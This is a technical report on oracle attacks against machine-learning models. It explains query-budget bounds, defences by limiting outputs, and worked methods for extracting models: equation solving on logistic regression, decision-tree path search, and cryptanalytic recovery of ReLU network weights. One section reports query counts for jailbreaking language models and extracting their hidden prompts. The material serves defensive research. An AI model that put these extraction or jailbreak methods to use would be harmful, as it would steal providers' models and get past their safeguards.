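# Oracle attacks on machine-learning models and how limiting what the attacker sees counters them

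## What an oracle attack is

An oracle attack is an attack on a machine-learning model by someone who can query the model but cannot see inside it. The attacker sends chosen inputs, records the outputs and uses that record to carry out the attack. Companies commonly keep their models on their own servers and offer access through a website, chat window or programming interface, so customers and attackers see only the models' outputs, such as a spam filter's predictions or a chatbot's generated text. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this query access, which its 2025 glossary describes as a capability to "issue queries to a trained machine learning model and obtain predictions or generations".

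The model is a function f. The attacker picks an input x, the model computes f(x), and the provider (whoever runs the model) decides which version of f(x) to send back. One input and its answer make up one query. A model that an attacker can query but not inspect is an oracle, and the number of queries the attacker can make, or that the provider allows, is the query budget. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a formal framework for comparing what different attackers know, includes the budget in its definition of a query oracle, as a state that records the number of queries left.

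The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how they choose the inputs. Suppose a bank's loan classifier reads an applicant's income, debts and years in work and picks one of five outcomes: approve, approve a smaller loan, ask for a guarantor, refer to a loan officer, or decline. An attacker wants to find the income at which a particular applicant starts to get full approval, and already knows that $20,000 is too little and $60,000 is enough. With fixed queries, all chosen before seeing any answer, finding that income to within $10 takes about 4,000 applications, one for every $10 step. With adaptive queries, each answer guides the next input. The attacker tries $40,000, checks whether it gets full approval, discards the half of the range that is ruled out, and repeats. Twelve queries are enough, provided the outcome switches only once in the range. At the income the attacker finds,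 the application lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier changes from one label to another.

### From a full explanation to silence

The twelve-query search uses only the name of the outcome, but many providers return more. The table gives seven versions of the answer to one application from someone who earns $40,000, starting with the most detailed.

| What the answer contains | What the attacker reads |
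|---|---|
| Explanation | All the logits below, and a note that each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.05 to the logit for "approve" and changes no other |
| Logits | Approve 2.0; smaller loan 1.2; guarantor 0.3; loan officer −0.5; decline −1.0 |
| Full probabilities | 0.5669; 0.2547; 0.1036; 0.0465; 0.0282 |
| Top two probabilities | Approve 0.5669; smaller loan 0.2547 |
| Rounded score | Approve, 0.6 |
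| Label only | Approve |
| No reply | Nothing |

A score is any number a model gives for a possible answer. Logits are the raw scores. To turn them into probabilities, the model raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all five results. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the conversion discards the overall level of the logits and keeps the differences between them.

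Only those differences matter to an attacker looking for the income threshold. Suppose that income affects the logits linearly, as the note in the first row implies. With the explanation, the attacker needs only one query. "Approve" leads "smaller loan" by 0.8 and each $1,000 of income is worth 0.05, so the lead disappears when income is $16,000 lower, at $24,000. With logits and no explanation, the attacker needs a second query at another income to measure the slope. Full probabilities work as well as logits, because the logarithm of 0.5669 divided by 0.2547 is also 0.8. The top two probabilities are enough if they belong to the two outcomes in question, so in that case cutting five probabilities down to two doesn't hinder this attacker. Rounding to 0.6 does, and with labels alone the attacker again needs twelve queries and gets an approximate answer.

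Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank one oracle above a second if an efficient procedure can compute the second oracle's answer from the first's. For example, anyone who has the scores can find the label by picking the largest, but the scores cannot be computed from the label. The table follows this ranking from logits downwards. The place of explanations in the top row is less certain because they vary so much. A letter that cites "high existing debt" may reveal less than five exact logits would. An attacker can also learn from silence if the bank withholds its answer only from applications that look suspicious, since each refusal then reveals something about what the bank finds suspicious.

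### Four aims

Attackers use these answers in four main ways. Some try to recover the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, such as the weight that the loan classifier gives to income. With exact scores, they can sometimes do this by solving equations. Others try only to copy the model's behaviour, by training their own model, a surrogate, on the oracle's answers until it makes the same decisions, even if its parameters differ. Both are called model extraction.

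A fraudster mainly wants to get past the model, and so looks for inputs that it gets wrong, such as the smallest change to a hopeless application that turns "decline" into "approve". Security researchers call this evasion and the altered input an adversarial example. The remaining aim is to learn about the training data, for instance whether a named person was among the past borrowers whose records the bank used to train its classifier.

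One aim often serves another, as when an attacker copies a model in order to evade it. The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on a model hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. The attackers made up their own inputs, had the hosted model label them and trained a surrogate on the result. They then built adversarial examples against the surrogate, whose internals they could see, and sent them to the hosted model, which misclassified 84.24% of them.

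### A term from watermarking and cryptography

Papernot and colleagues trace the oracle threat model to cryptography, but researchers on digital watermarks also discussed oracle attacks well before the current wave of work on neural networks. A digital watermark is a hidden pattern in an image or recording that a detector can find using a secret key. An attacker with access to the detector can submit altered copies and learn whether each one still carries the mark. According to *SurFree* (2020), a paper on fooling image classifiers, this literature goes back to 1997 and already contained the main ingredients of today's attacks, including the halving search for a boundary and a way to estimate slopes at a point on it.

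*Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) compares attacks on digital watermarks with attacks on machine-learning models. In an oracle attack on a watermark, the attacker looks for the smallest change to a marked image that makes the detector report no mark. In evasion, the attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier return the label the attacker wants. These are the same optimisation problem, so "oracle attack" in its older use meant the counterpart of evasion. Watermark researchers called working out the hidden pattern itself "watermark estimation", which the paper matches to model extraction.

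Break Our Watermarking System, a public contest, showed that attackers can work out a detector's secret design from its yes-or-no answers. The organisers gave researchers three marked images and three months of online access to the detector. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) describe how their team submitted images damaged in particular ways. The detector still found the mark in one severely degraded image, which pointed to the kind of image data that carried it. The team then damaged that data until the mark vanished and repaired it piece by piece, undoing any repair that brought the mark back. For one image, amplifying four numbers out of an estimated 49,152 was enough to remove the mark. Craver and colleagues estimate that reverse-engineering the design takes dozens of queries, compared with hundreds or thousands for an automatic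 method, and credit part of the difference to what they already knew about how people design watermarks. Because such knowledge can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, it is harder to set a safe query limit.

In machine learning, the founding case was spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who can submit any message to a filter and sees only whether it passes. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and an ideal sales pitch. The goal is a message that passes with the least change from the ideal pitch, where some changes may count more than others. For linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold, Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When features can take any numerical value,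 the attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest change that works. When features are either present or absent, as words are, and every change counts equally, the attacker is sure to find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

Lowd and Meek also showed that, when each feature is either present or absent, deciding whether a given feature can affect the verdict at all is NP-complete. This means that no efficient general method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The spammer succeeds anyway, with partial knowledge of the filter, so a defender who makes a model hard to copy may still leave it easy to fool.

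Later authors use the term in different ways. Papernot and colleagues use it in their introduction for attacks that extract the model, and further on for any attack that sends crafted inputs and observes the outputs. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), defines the term broadly in its glossary, but its classification counts only extraction and the attacks on training data as oracle attacks and puts evasion under a separate heading, which is nearly the reverse of the watermarking usage. *AI Product Security*, a primer for developers at the telecoms company Ericsson (Isaac and Reno, 2023), treats "oracle attack" as another name for model extraction and then lists two attacks on training data as types of it. NIST withdrew its 2019 draft in 2023. The 2025 edition of the replacement, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev,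 Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has no oracle category in its index of attacks. It puts model extraction and membership inference (testing whether a record was in the training data) under privacy, and black-box evasion under integrity.

This report uses "oracle attack" in the wide sense, to mean any attack that works through queries, whatever the attacker's aim. Sorting attacks by the harm they do makes sense for a standards agency, but it is less helpful to a provider deciding what to put in an answer, because the same returned score can serve all four aims.

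### Less in each answer, or fewer answers

A provider who wants to keep serving customers can counter such attacks by putting less information into each answer or by giving fewer answers. Papernot and colleagues compare attacks by the same two quantities, the information that the oracle returns and the number of queries. The two defences work together. In the loan example, moving from logits to labels raises the number of queries the attacker needs from two to twelve. If the bank also caps each customer at ten queries, the attacker can no longer place the threshold within $10 but can still place it within $40, which is as good for most purposes. A defence of this kind usually makes the attacker's result less precise or forces the attacker to use more queries, and whether that is enough depends on what the attacker needs. Counting the information in bits makes this trade-off more precise.

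Limiting what a model reveals and how many queries it accepts also burdens honest users. A rejected applicant has a fair interest in the reasons, and a business customer may need probabilities to decide which cases to check by hand. Query limits also restrict legitimate users who submit many queries. Isaac and Reno recommend throttling because an oracle attack depends on how many queries the attacker can submit. They add that frequent updates can change the model before the attacker has collected enough. They also note that limiting queries fails if a company built its product on a publicly available model, because the attacker can do most of the work on the public version at their own pace and send only a few queries to the product itself.

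An adaptive attacker knows the defence and alters the attack to suit it, as any serious attacker will. The term is separate from adaptive queries, since an adaptive attacker may send a fixed list. Gradient masking shows why so many results depend on whether the attacker is adaptive. In this defence, the provider trains the model so that its scores barely move when an input changes slightly. An attacker who searches for the direction in which a score falls fastest finds slopes close to zero and fails, so a test against that attacker alone makes the defence look strong. An adaptive attacker trains a surrogate model on the real model's answers, follows the surrogate's slopes to find an adversarial example, and submits it to the real model. This tends to work because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. Papernot and colleagues conclude that such an attack can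 get round any defence that hides the slopes but leaves the model's underlying errors in place.

Some watermark designers made their detectors answer randomly near the decision boundary so that attackers couldn't locate it exactly. Quiring and colleagues report that attackers can construct a substitute boundary and use that instead, and they advise machine-learning researchers to borrow the idea only with great care. Rounding or withholding a model's score similarly hides its gradient but doesn't correct any of the model's wrong decisions. In a fair test of either measure, the attacker knows exactly how the provider limits its answers, has a realistic query budget, and can redesign the attack around both.

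## How much information one answer can carry

In the loan example, the attacker needs twelve answers of "approve" or "not approve" to locate an income threshold to within $10. No strategy could guarantee this with eleven. The threshold may lie in any of the 4,000 steps of $10 between $20,000 and $60,000, but eleven yes/no answers can form only 2^11, or 2,048, different sequences. Some thresholds in different steps would therefore produce the same sequence, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart. Twelve answers can form 4,096 sequences, enough for each step to have its own.

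### The counting bound

The same argument works for any secret. Suppose that the secret has K possible values and that each noise-free answer has M possible values. After N queries the attacker has seen one of at most M^N sequences of answers. To be certain of the secret, the attacker needs each of its K values to lead to a different sequence, so M^N must be at least K. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the counting bound:

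N ≥ log K / log M

With base-2 logarithms, information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The secret contains log₂ K bits, and one answer can carry at most log₂ M of them.

*Group Testing* (2019), a survey of ways to find a few defective items by testing many at once, gives this argument for yes/no tests. The bound holds whether the tester fixes all the tests in advance or adapts each one to earlier results. An attacker who guesses after N yes/no answers has a chance of being right of at most 2^N divided by the number of possible values. If the bank stops the attacker after ten queries, the chance of naming the right $10 step is at most 1,024 in 4,000, or about 26%.

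A simple loan classifier might multiply each of 1,000 facts about the applicant by a weight and add a constant, which makes 1,001 parameters. An attacker who wants each parameter to 20 bits, or about six decimal digits, needs 20,020 bits in total. If the bank answers only yes or no, that takes at least 20,020 queries. If it returns a probability to two decimals, each answer has 101 possible values and carries at most 6.66 bits, so the minimum is 3,007 queries. If each answer carries 53 bits, the precision of the number format that most software uses, the minimum is 378.

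These numbers are lower bounds, and an attacker may not be able to reach them. To do so, the attacker would have to find inputs for which every possible answer is equally likely, whatever the earlier answers were, and then work out the parameters from the replies. The standard attack on such a model solves one equation for each unknown, so it needs 1,001 exact scores, compared with the lower bound of 378. Badly chosen inputs reveal much less per answer. If the bank approves 99% of randomly generated applications, each label carries at most 0.08 bits on average, so an attacker who keeps sending random applications needs at least 248,000 of them. The halving search does well because it picks inputs for which both answers are equally likely.

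*Re-Search* (2026), a study of how language models develop ideas in a two-player questioning game, derives the same ceiling of log₂ M bits per answer and shows that it also holds for noisy answers. There is no corresponding minimum, since an extra question may add no information.

### Errors and noise

Real answers may contain noise, and an attacker may accept some risk of being wrong. Mutual information allows for both. It measures, in bits, how much an answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the secret on average. It can't exceed the information in either the answer or the secret. For a secret with two equally likely values, a yes/no answer that is wrong at random 11% of the time carries half a bit.

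Fano's inequality turns mutual information into a minimum number of queries. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by asking how much uncertainty can remain once the attacker has made a guess. Let ε be the chance that the guess is wrong, and suppose that all K values were equally likely at the start. Whether the guess is right is a yes/no matter, worth at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, finding the true value takes at most another log₂ K bits, but this happens only a fraction ε of the time. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ K. The queries must have supplied the rest, and if C is the most information that one answer can carry, then:

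N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / C

For the 1,001 parameters, yes/no answers and a 1% risk of error, Fano's inequality requires at least 19,819 queries, which is 201 fewer than the counting bound. But that many queries isn't enough, because *Group Testing* shows that an attacker with 19,819 noise-free yes/no answers succeeds with probability at most 2^−201, which is practically zero. Fano's inequality is the looser of the two tools when answers are exact, but it still applies when they aren't.

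An attacker saves far more queries by accepting less precision. Scarlett and Cevher's version of the inequality for approximate answers divides K by the largest number of values that count as close enough to any one guess. Finding the loan threshold to within $40 instead of $10 divides K by four, which is why ten queries were enough. Recovering 10 bits per parameter instead of 20 halves the minimum number of yes/no queries to 10,010. An attacker who only needs a copy that usually makes the same decisions may need far fewer bits than one who wants the exact parameters.

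A provider can reduce C by adding random noise to the scores. If the noise follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the limit comes from a formula of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory:

C = ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

The signal variance measures how much the exact score varies across the possible values of the secret. The noise variance measures how much the added noise changes the score.

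| Signal variance / noise variance | Most bits per answer | Minimum queries for 20,020 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.33 | about 6,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | about 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0072 | about 2.8 million |

Light noise gives little protection. From the top row to the middle row, the noise variance rises a hundredfold, but the minimum number of queries an attacker needs rises less than sevenfold. The next hundredfold increase in variance multiplies that minimum by about 70. These minimums already account for an attacker who repeats queries to average out the noise.

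C has to be the maximum over everything the attacker might already know, because a question that reveals almost nothing at the start can reveal much more later. At the beginning of the loan search, asking whether an income of $20,010 gets full approval yields about 0.003 bits, since the answer is almost certainly no. Once the attacker has narrowed the threshold to between $20,000 and $20,020, the same question yields a full bit. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) treats this as the main obstacle for a provider who wants to limit how much information it gives out. Noise that makes each answer safe on its own may be too weak against someone who has seen the earlier answers. In the paper's scheme, the provider tracks what an attacker could have inferred so far and uses that to set the noise for each new answer. The paper proves that the total leak then grows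 only in proportion to the number of queries, even if the attacker adapts.

### Measurements on language models

A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of words and still carry almost no information about what an attacker wants, so counting possible answers is of little use. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimated the useful information directly. They tested seven language models from 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. The attacks tried to obtain harmful output, extract the developer's hidden instructions, or recover text that the researchers had made a model forget. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 faced only the first kind. For each setting, the researchers trained a separate model to estimate how many bits a response carried about whether the attack succeeded, and compared this with the number of queries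 the attack took.

When the attackers saw only the text of the answer, they needed about a thousand queries. With logits as well, they needed about a hundred, and with the model's reasoning, a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to earlier responses, the number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the information per query. On a log-log plot, this relationship has a slope of −1, and the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks with fixed queries did not use the extra information and gained little from it, with slopes between −0.32 and 0.26.

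Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that showing logits or reasoning leaks about half a bit more per query. They also find that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the bits leaked per query. By that rule, the extra half bit can cut a thousand queries to a few dozen only if the answer text alone leaks very little, about one or two hundredths of a bit. Making the models' wording less random also reduced the leak and raised the number of queries needed, though the most restrictive settings tested were outside the range that providers normally use.

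### The printed bound fails for yes/no secrets

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a minimum number of queries, N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I, where I is the information per query. They state it for any kind of secret, including yes/no facts, but it is wrong for those. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be yes or no, and the model truthfully reveals which. The answer carries 1 bit, which is all the information the secret contains, so the attacker needs only one query. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6, which would mean seven queries.

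The formula also fails when answers are noisy. For the yes/no answer that is wrong 11% of the time and carries half a bit, it gives a minimum of 14 queries for a 1% risk of error. But if the errors are independent, an attacker who asks seven times and takes the majority answer is wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

The mistake is in the last steps of the proof, which go from an upper bound of log₂(1/ε) on the remaining uncertainty to a lower bound of log₂(1/ε) on the information gained. Fano's inequality implies that the information gained is at least the secret's initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty. The proof therefore establishes only that the gain exceeds the initial uncertainty minus log₂(1/ε). For a yes/no secret and a 1% risk of error (ε = 0.01), this lower bound is negative, so it rules nothing out.

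Scarlett and Cevher warn that the usual simplified form of Fano's inequality is also meaningless for a two-valued secret. In the form they give instead, when the two values are equally likely, an attacker who guesses the secret with error probability ε must gain at least 1 − H₂(ε) bits, where H₂(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.01 this is 0.92 bits, which one truthful answer supplies.

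The version of Kaneko and Baldwin's paper published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still contains the faulty theorem and proof. Their university, MBZUAI, repeated the formula in an article for general readers, *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025). *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, uses the formula to analyse the efficiency of its attack.

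For secrets with many equally likely values, K in number, Kaneko and Baldwin also correctly give the standard Fano bound, whose numerator is (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1. Their shorter formula is also valid for these secrets if K is large enough. At a 1% risk of error, K must be at least 211. But the shorter formula gives far too low a bound for long secrets. If a hidden prompt contains 1,000 bits, the attacker must gain at least 989 of them, while the shorter formula gives a minimum of 6.6.

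The researchers estimated the information about whether an attack had succeeded, even when the goal was to recover a long hidden text, so the experiments don't settle the matter. The inverse relation between information and queries is a useful finding about these models and attacks, but it doesn't show that no attacker could do better, which a provider would need to know before relying on the formula to set a query limit.

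Some of the most sensitive secrets are yes/no facts, such as whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. A single label could in principle reveal such a secret, so the provider has to keep the relevant information far below one bit. Zhu and colleagues limit it to about 0.0000000003 bits per answer, which adds up to less than 0.0004 bits after a million queries. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether a record was in the training data can then reach at most 51.08%, which matches the 1 − H₂(ε) formula.

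Under this limit, the classifier still labeled 87.79% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The noise could stay small because predictions change little when the training data changes. Hiding the model's parameters is harder, because the scores that customers pay for depend directly on them.

### Computing cost and prior knowledge

All these bounds assume an attacker with unlimited computing power. A defender can rely on them because a faster computer can't extract information that the answers don't contain. However, an attacker who has enough information may still lack the computing power to use it. For example, a few hundred bits of matching plain and encrypted text are enough to determine the 128-bit key of a well-designed cipher, but there are far too many possible keys to try in practice. Similarly, the answers may determine a model's parameters even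 when the parameters are hard to compute from them.

The count of bits also has to include everything the attacker can observe. MBZUAI points out that response times and caching (storing earlier results for reuse) can reveal information that analyzing the text alone would miss. A bank that returns only "approve" or "decline" reveals more than one bit per query if its response time depends on how close the decision was.

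Prior knowledge lowers the floor, because K counts only the possibilities the attacker hasn't ruled out. If some values are more likely than others, the secret contains fewer than log₂ K bits before the first query. Background material can have the same effect. In *Re-Search*, the questioner may receive a survey of the field before the game starts, and the analysis counts what the survey reveals about the hidden solution separately from what the answers reveal. Zhu and colleagues likewise limit only how much an attacker improves on prior knowledge. Someone who already has a hospital's patient list may be nearly certain whose records the model was trained on, however little the model's answers reveal.

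When a product is built on a public model, an attacker may already know almost all of its parameters. Suppose the bank had taken a published classifier with 1,001 parameters and changed only 11 of them, and the attacker knew which. The unknown information would shrink from 20,020 bits to 220. The attacker would then need at least 220 queries with yes/no answers, 34 with probabilities to two decimals, or five with 53-bit answers.

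## Recovering a model's parameters from exact numerical outputs

Logistic regression is one of the simplest and most widely used classifiers, and anyone who sees its exact scores can work out its parameters with school algebra. Like the loan classifier with 1,001 parameters, it adds up the d weighted features of an input x and a constant b, the bias. The total, w·x + b, is the logit, which the model converts into the probability p of a "yes":

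p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The attacker reverses the conversion. The logarithm of p / (1 − p) is the logit again, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias:

w·x + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

An attacker can recover d weights and one bias with d + 1 queries, as long as none of the resulting equations follows from the others. For example, if a model has two features, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, the attacker needs three queries.

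| Input | Probability returned | Logit | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5, so w₂ = −1 |

Even with the four decimals shown here, the attacker gets 1.9992, −1.0003 and 0.5002. The choice of inputs matters more than the number of decimals. An attacker who sent (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would learn nothing about the second weight, because the third equation follows from the first two.

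The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them as one batch. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so a model that a bank trained on ten million past loans takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a thousand.

### Amazon and BigML in 2016

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that model extraction worked on commercial services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the machine-learning company BigML all returned high-precision probabilities at the time. The researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then extracted them through the ordinary prediction interface. Their four main examples took between 650 and 4,013 queries each, and each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

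The 650-query example was an Amazon model that sorted images of handwritten digits into ten classes, and copying it cost $0.07. Each class had a bias and a weight for each of 64 features, which makes 650 parameters. Tramèr and colleagues sent one query per parameter and fitted the copy with the kind of optimisation normally used for training. With exact probabilities, 65 queries would have been enough in principle, because the probabilities in each answer give the differences between the logits, as in the loan example, and these differences are linear functions of the 64 features.

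By default, Amazon also sorted numerical features into bins before applying the weights. The attackers used binary search to find the bin edges, where the output jumped. Because Amazon placed the edges so that each bin held an equal share of the training data, the attackers also learned how that data was distributed.

Equation solving doesn't work on decision trees, the models that BigML customers could charge others to use. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests that lead to one of many leaves, each with a label and a confidence value. The confidence reflects the training records that ended at that leaf, so there is no formula to invert. But the confidence often differs from leaf to leaf, so Tramèr and colleagues used it together with the label to identify the path an input had taken.

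Suppose a bank uses such a tree, and an applicant who earns $50,000 gets the answer "approve, 0.871". The attacker changes only the income. At $0 the answer is "decline, 0.932" and at $100,000 it is "approve, 0.964", so the tree must test income. Binary searches then show that the 0.871 answer applies between $40,000 and $60,000. An attacker who saw only labels would find the lower threshold but miss the upper one, because the label is "approve" on both sides of it. The attacker repeats the search for every feature and every new leaf until no unexplored leaves remain.

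The method works less well when several leaves share an identifier because their confidence values don't distinguish them. One BigML tree, trained on a survey about steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers, and the basic search produced a copy that agreed with it on 92.45% of test inputs. But BigML also let customers with incomplete data leave some features blank, and answered with the value at the point in the tree where the missing feature was needed. This let the researchers explore the tree from the top down, and with 4,013 queries they got a copy that matched on every test input.

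Extraction can also reduce the number of queries other attacks need. An earlier attack on a facial-recognition model needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face from the training data, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in it. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy.

### Kinks in a neural network

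A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, as logistic regression does, and then applies an activation function to the total z. Most research on exact extraction concerns networks that use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero:

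ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A neuron is active when its total is positive and inactive when it is negative.

Tramèr and colleagues also extracted small neural networks by optimisation. With five queries per parameter, their copy of a network with 20 hidden neurons agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. But this method can produce parameters that only approximate the original ones. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) found a way to recover the parameters to many decimal places. They borrowed the idea from differential cryptanalysis, in which a codebreaker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and compares the results.

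The method relies on a simple property of ReLU networks. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. When a neuron switches, the output has a kink: its value doesn't jump, but its slope does. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 4)

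The first neuron has the same weights and bias as the logistic regression above. The attacker knows how many neurons the network has and how they are connected, but not their weights or biases.

The attacker first looks for a kink by holding x₂ at 0 and varying x₁. At each point tested, the attacker estimates the slope from two queries close together, a method called finite differences. At x₁ = −1 the output is −3 and the slope is −1. At x₁ = 1 the output is 2.5 and the slope is 5. Since the slopes differ, there must be a kink in between. A halving search would find it, but Carlini and colleagues also use a quicker method, which extends the two straight lines until they meet. Here they meet at x₁ = −0.25, where the output should be −3.75, and one more query confirms this. If the real output were different, the interval would contain more than one kink and the attacker would go back to halving.

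Next, the attacker measures the slopes in both input directions on each side of the kink.

| | Slope along x₁ | Slope along x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | −1 | −1 |
| First neuron active | 5 | −4 |
| Change | 6 | −3 |

The second neuron contributes −1 to every slope on both sides, so it cancels out in the difference. The difference, (6, −3), is the first neuron's weights (2, −1) multiplied by 3, that neuron's weight in the output. The attacker also knows that the neuron's total is zero at the kink, so weights of 6 and −3 require a bias of 1.5, also three times the true value.

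The attacker doesn't need to know the factor of 3. Because 3·ReLU(z) equals ReLU(3z), a copy with weights (6, −3), bias 1.5 and an output weight of 1 computes the same function, so no query can distinguish it from the original. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists other changes that queries cannot detect, such as reordering the neurons in a layer. An attacker can therefore recover at most an equivalent network, which is as useful to them as the original.

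### Signs and deeper layers

A minus sign matters, unlike a positive factor. The functions 3·ReLU(z) and 3·ReLU(−z) differ only by the straight line 3z, so they have the same change of slope at the kink. The attacker therefore doesn't know yet on which side of the kink the neuron is active.

To find out which side of the kink this neuron is active on, the attacker changes the input in a way that moves this neuron's total but not the other neuron's. This requires the other neuron's weights, which the attacker has already recovered up to a factor from that neuron's own kink. Starting at the kink at (−0.25, 0), raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged, and the output rises by 0.9. The opposite change doesn't affect the output. An inactive neuron contributes nothing, so this neuron must be active on the side where x₁ was raised and x₂ lowered.

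This test works only when the layers are narrow enough for the attacker to control each neuron's total separately. For wider layers, Carlini and colleagues had to try all 2^n combinations of signs, where n is the number of neurons in the layer.

Once the attacker has recovered the whole first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and treat those as the inputs to the second layer. They recover each subsequent layer the same way until only the final linear step remains, which they solve as a system of linear equations.

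In deeper networks, kinks from all the layers appear mixed together, and the attacker has to sort them. Kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios between weights, while kinks from deeper layers give ratios that don't repeat, so the attacker collects many kinks and keeps those whose ratios match. About half of a layer's neurons are inactive at any given input, so the next layer's weights on them have no effect there. The attacker therefore has to piece together each deeper neuron's weights from several kinks.

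The largest network Carlini and colleagues attacked had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and a single output. They had trained it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They recovered its 100,480 parameters with about 3 million queries in under an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 30 billionths. A smaller network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries, and the copy's largest error was below one trillionth.

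For the larger network, this comes to about 30 queries per parameter, compared with one for logistic regression. Fewer might be enough, since the counting bound is about 57,000 queries in total if the attacker wants 30 bits per parameter and each answer carries up to 53 bits.

### Why the attack needs so many decimals

To measure the slope on one side of a kink, the attacker must stay very close to it, or another neuron may switch as well. According to Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, the attacker's steps are about 10^−5 and 10^−6, and the attacker must read output differences of 10^−11 or less.

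A finite difference divides the change in the output by the size of the step, which magnifies any error in the output. With a step of 10^−6 and an output of about 1, the error in the slope is around 10^−10 in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven, the error is around 0.1, too large to recover weights accurately. If the provider rounds the output to four decimals, the error can reach 100. Longer steps reduce these errors but make the attacker more likely to cross a second kink.

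Errors also grow from layer to layer. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, finite differences gave the first layer's weights to within about 10^−6, but the error grew to 10^−4 by the second layer, which could make the third layer impossible to recover. To reduce the error, they used the approximate weights to predict where a neuron's kinks should be, searched for the real kinks nearby, and solved for the weights again from those more exact positions.

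Carlini and colleagues wrote that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break the attack as they presented it. Later attacks work with rounded outputs and even with labels alone. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used only labels to copy networks of up to six hidden layers. Returning probabilities instead of logits gives no protection either, because the conversion is smooth and leaves the kinks visible, as Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out.

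### Towards larger networks

For some years, the signs were the main obstacle to extracting larger networks. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations of signs, too many to try. Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a method they call the neuron wiggle. The attacker starts at a kink of the target neuron and nudges the input in a direction that changes that neuron's total a lot and the others' totals as little as possible. The change in the target neuron's total reaches the output only if the neuron is active. The attacker therefore nudges in both directions and guesses that the neuron is active on the side where the output changes more. Other neurons sometimes make this guess wrong, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 kinks.

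The researchers tried their methods on a classifier for CIFAR-10 images with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. They found the signs of all 2,048 hidden neurons in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment assumed the attacker already knew the weights apart from their signs, so it did not extract the whole network. They report that when Foerster and colleagues combined the two steps in 2024, first recovering the weights up to sign and then finding the signs, the attack got no further than the third layer because the first step was failing.

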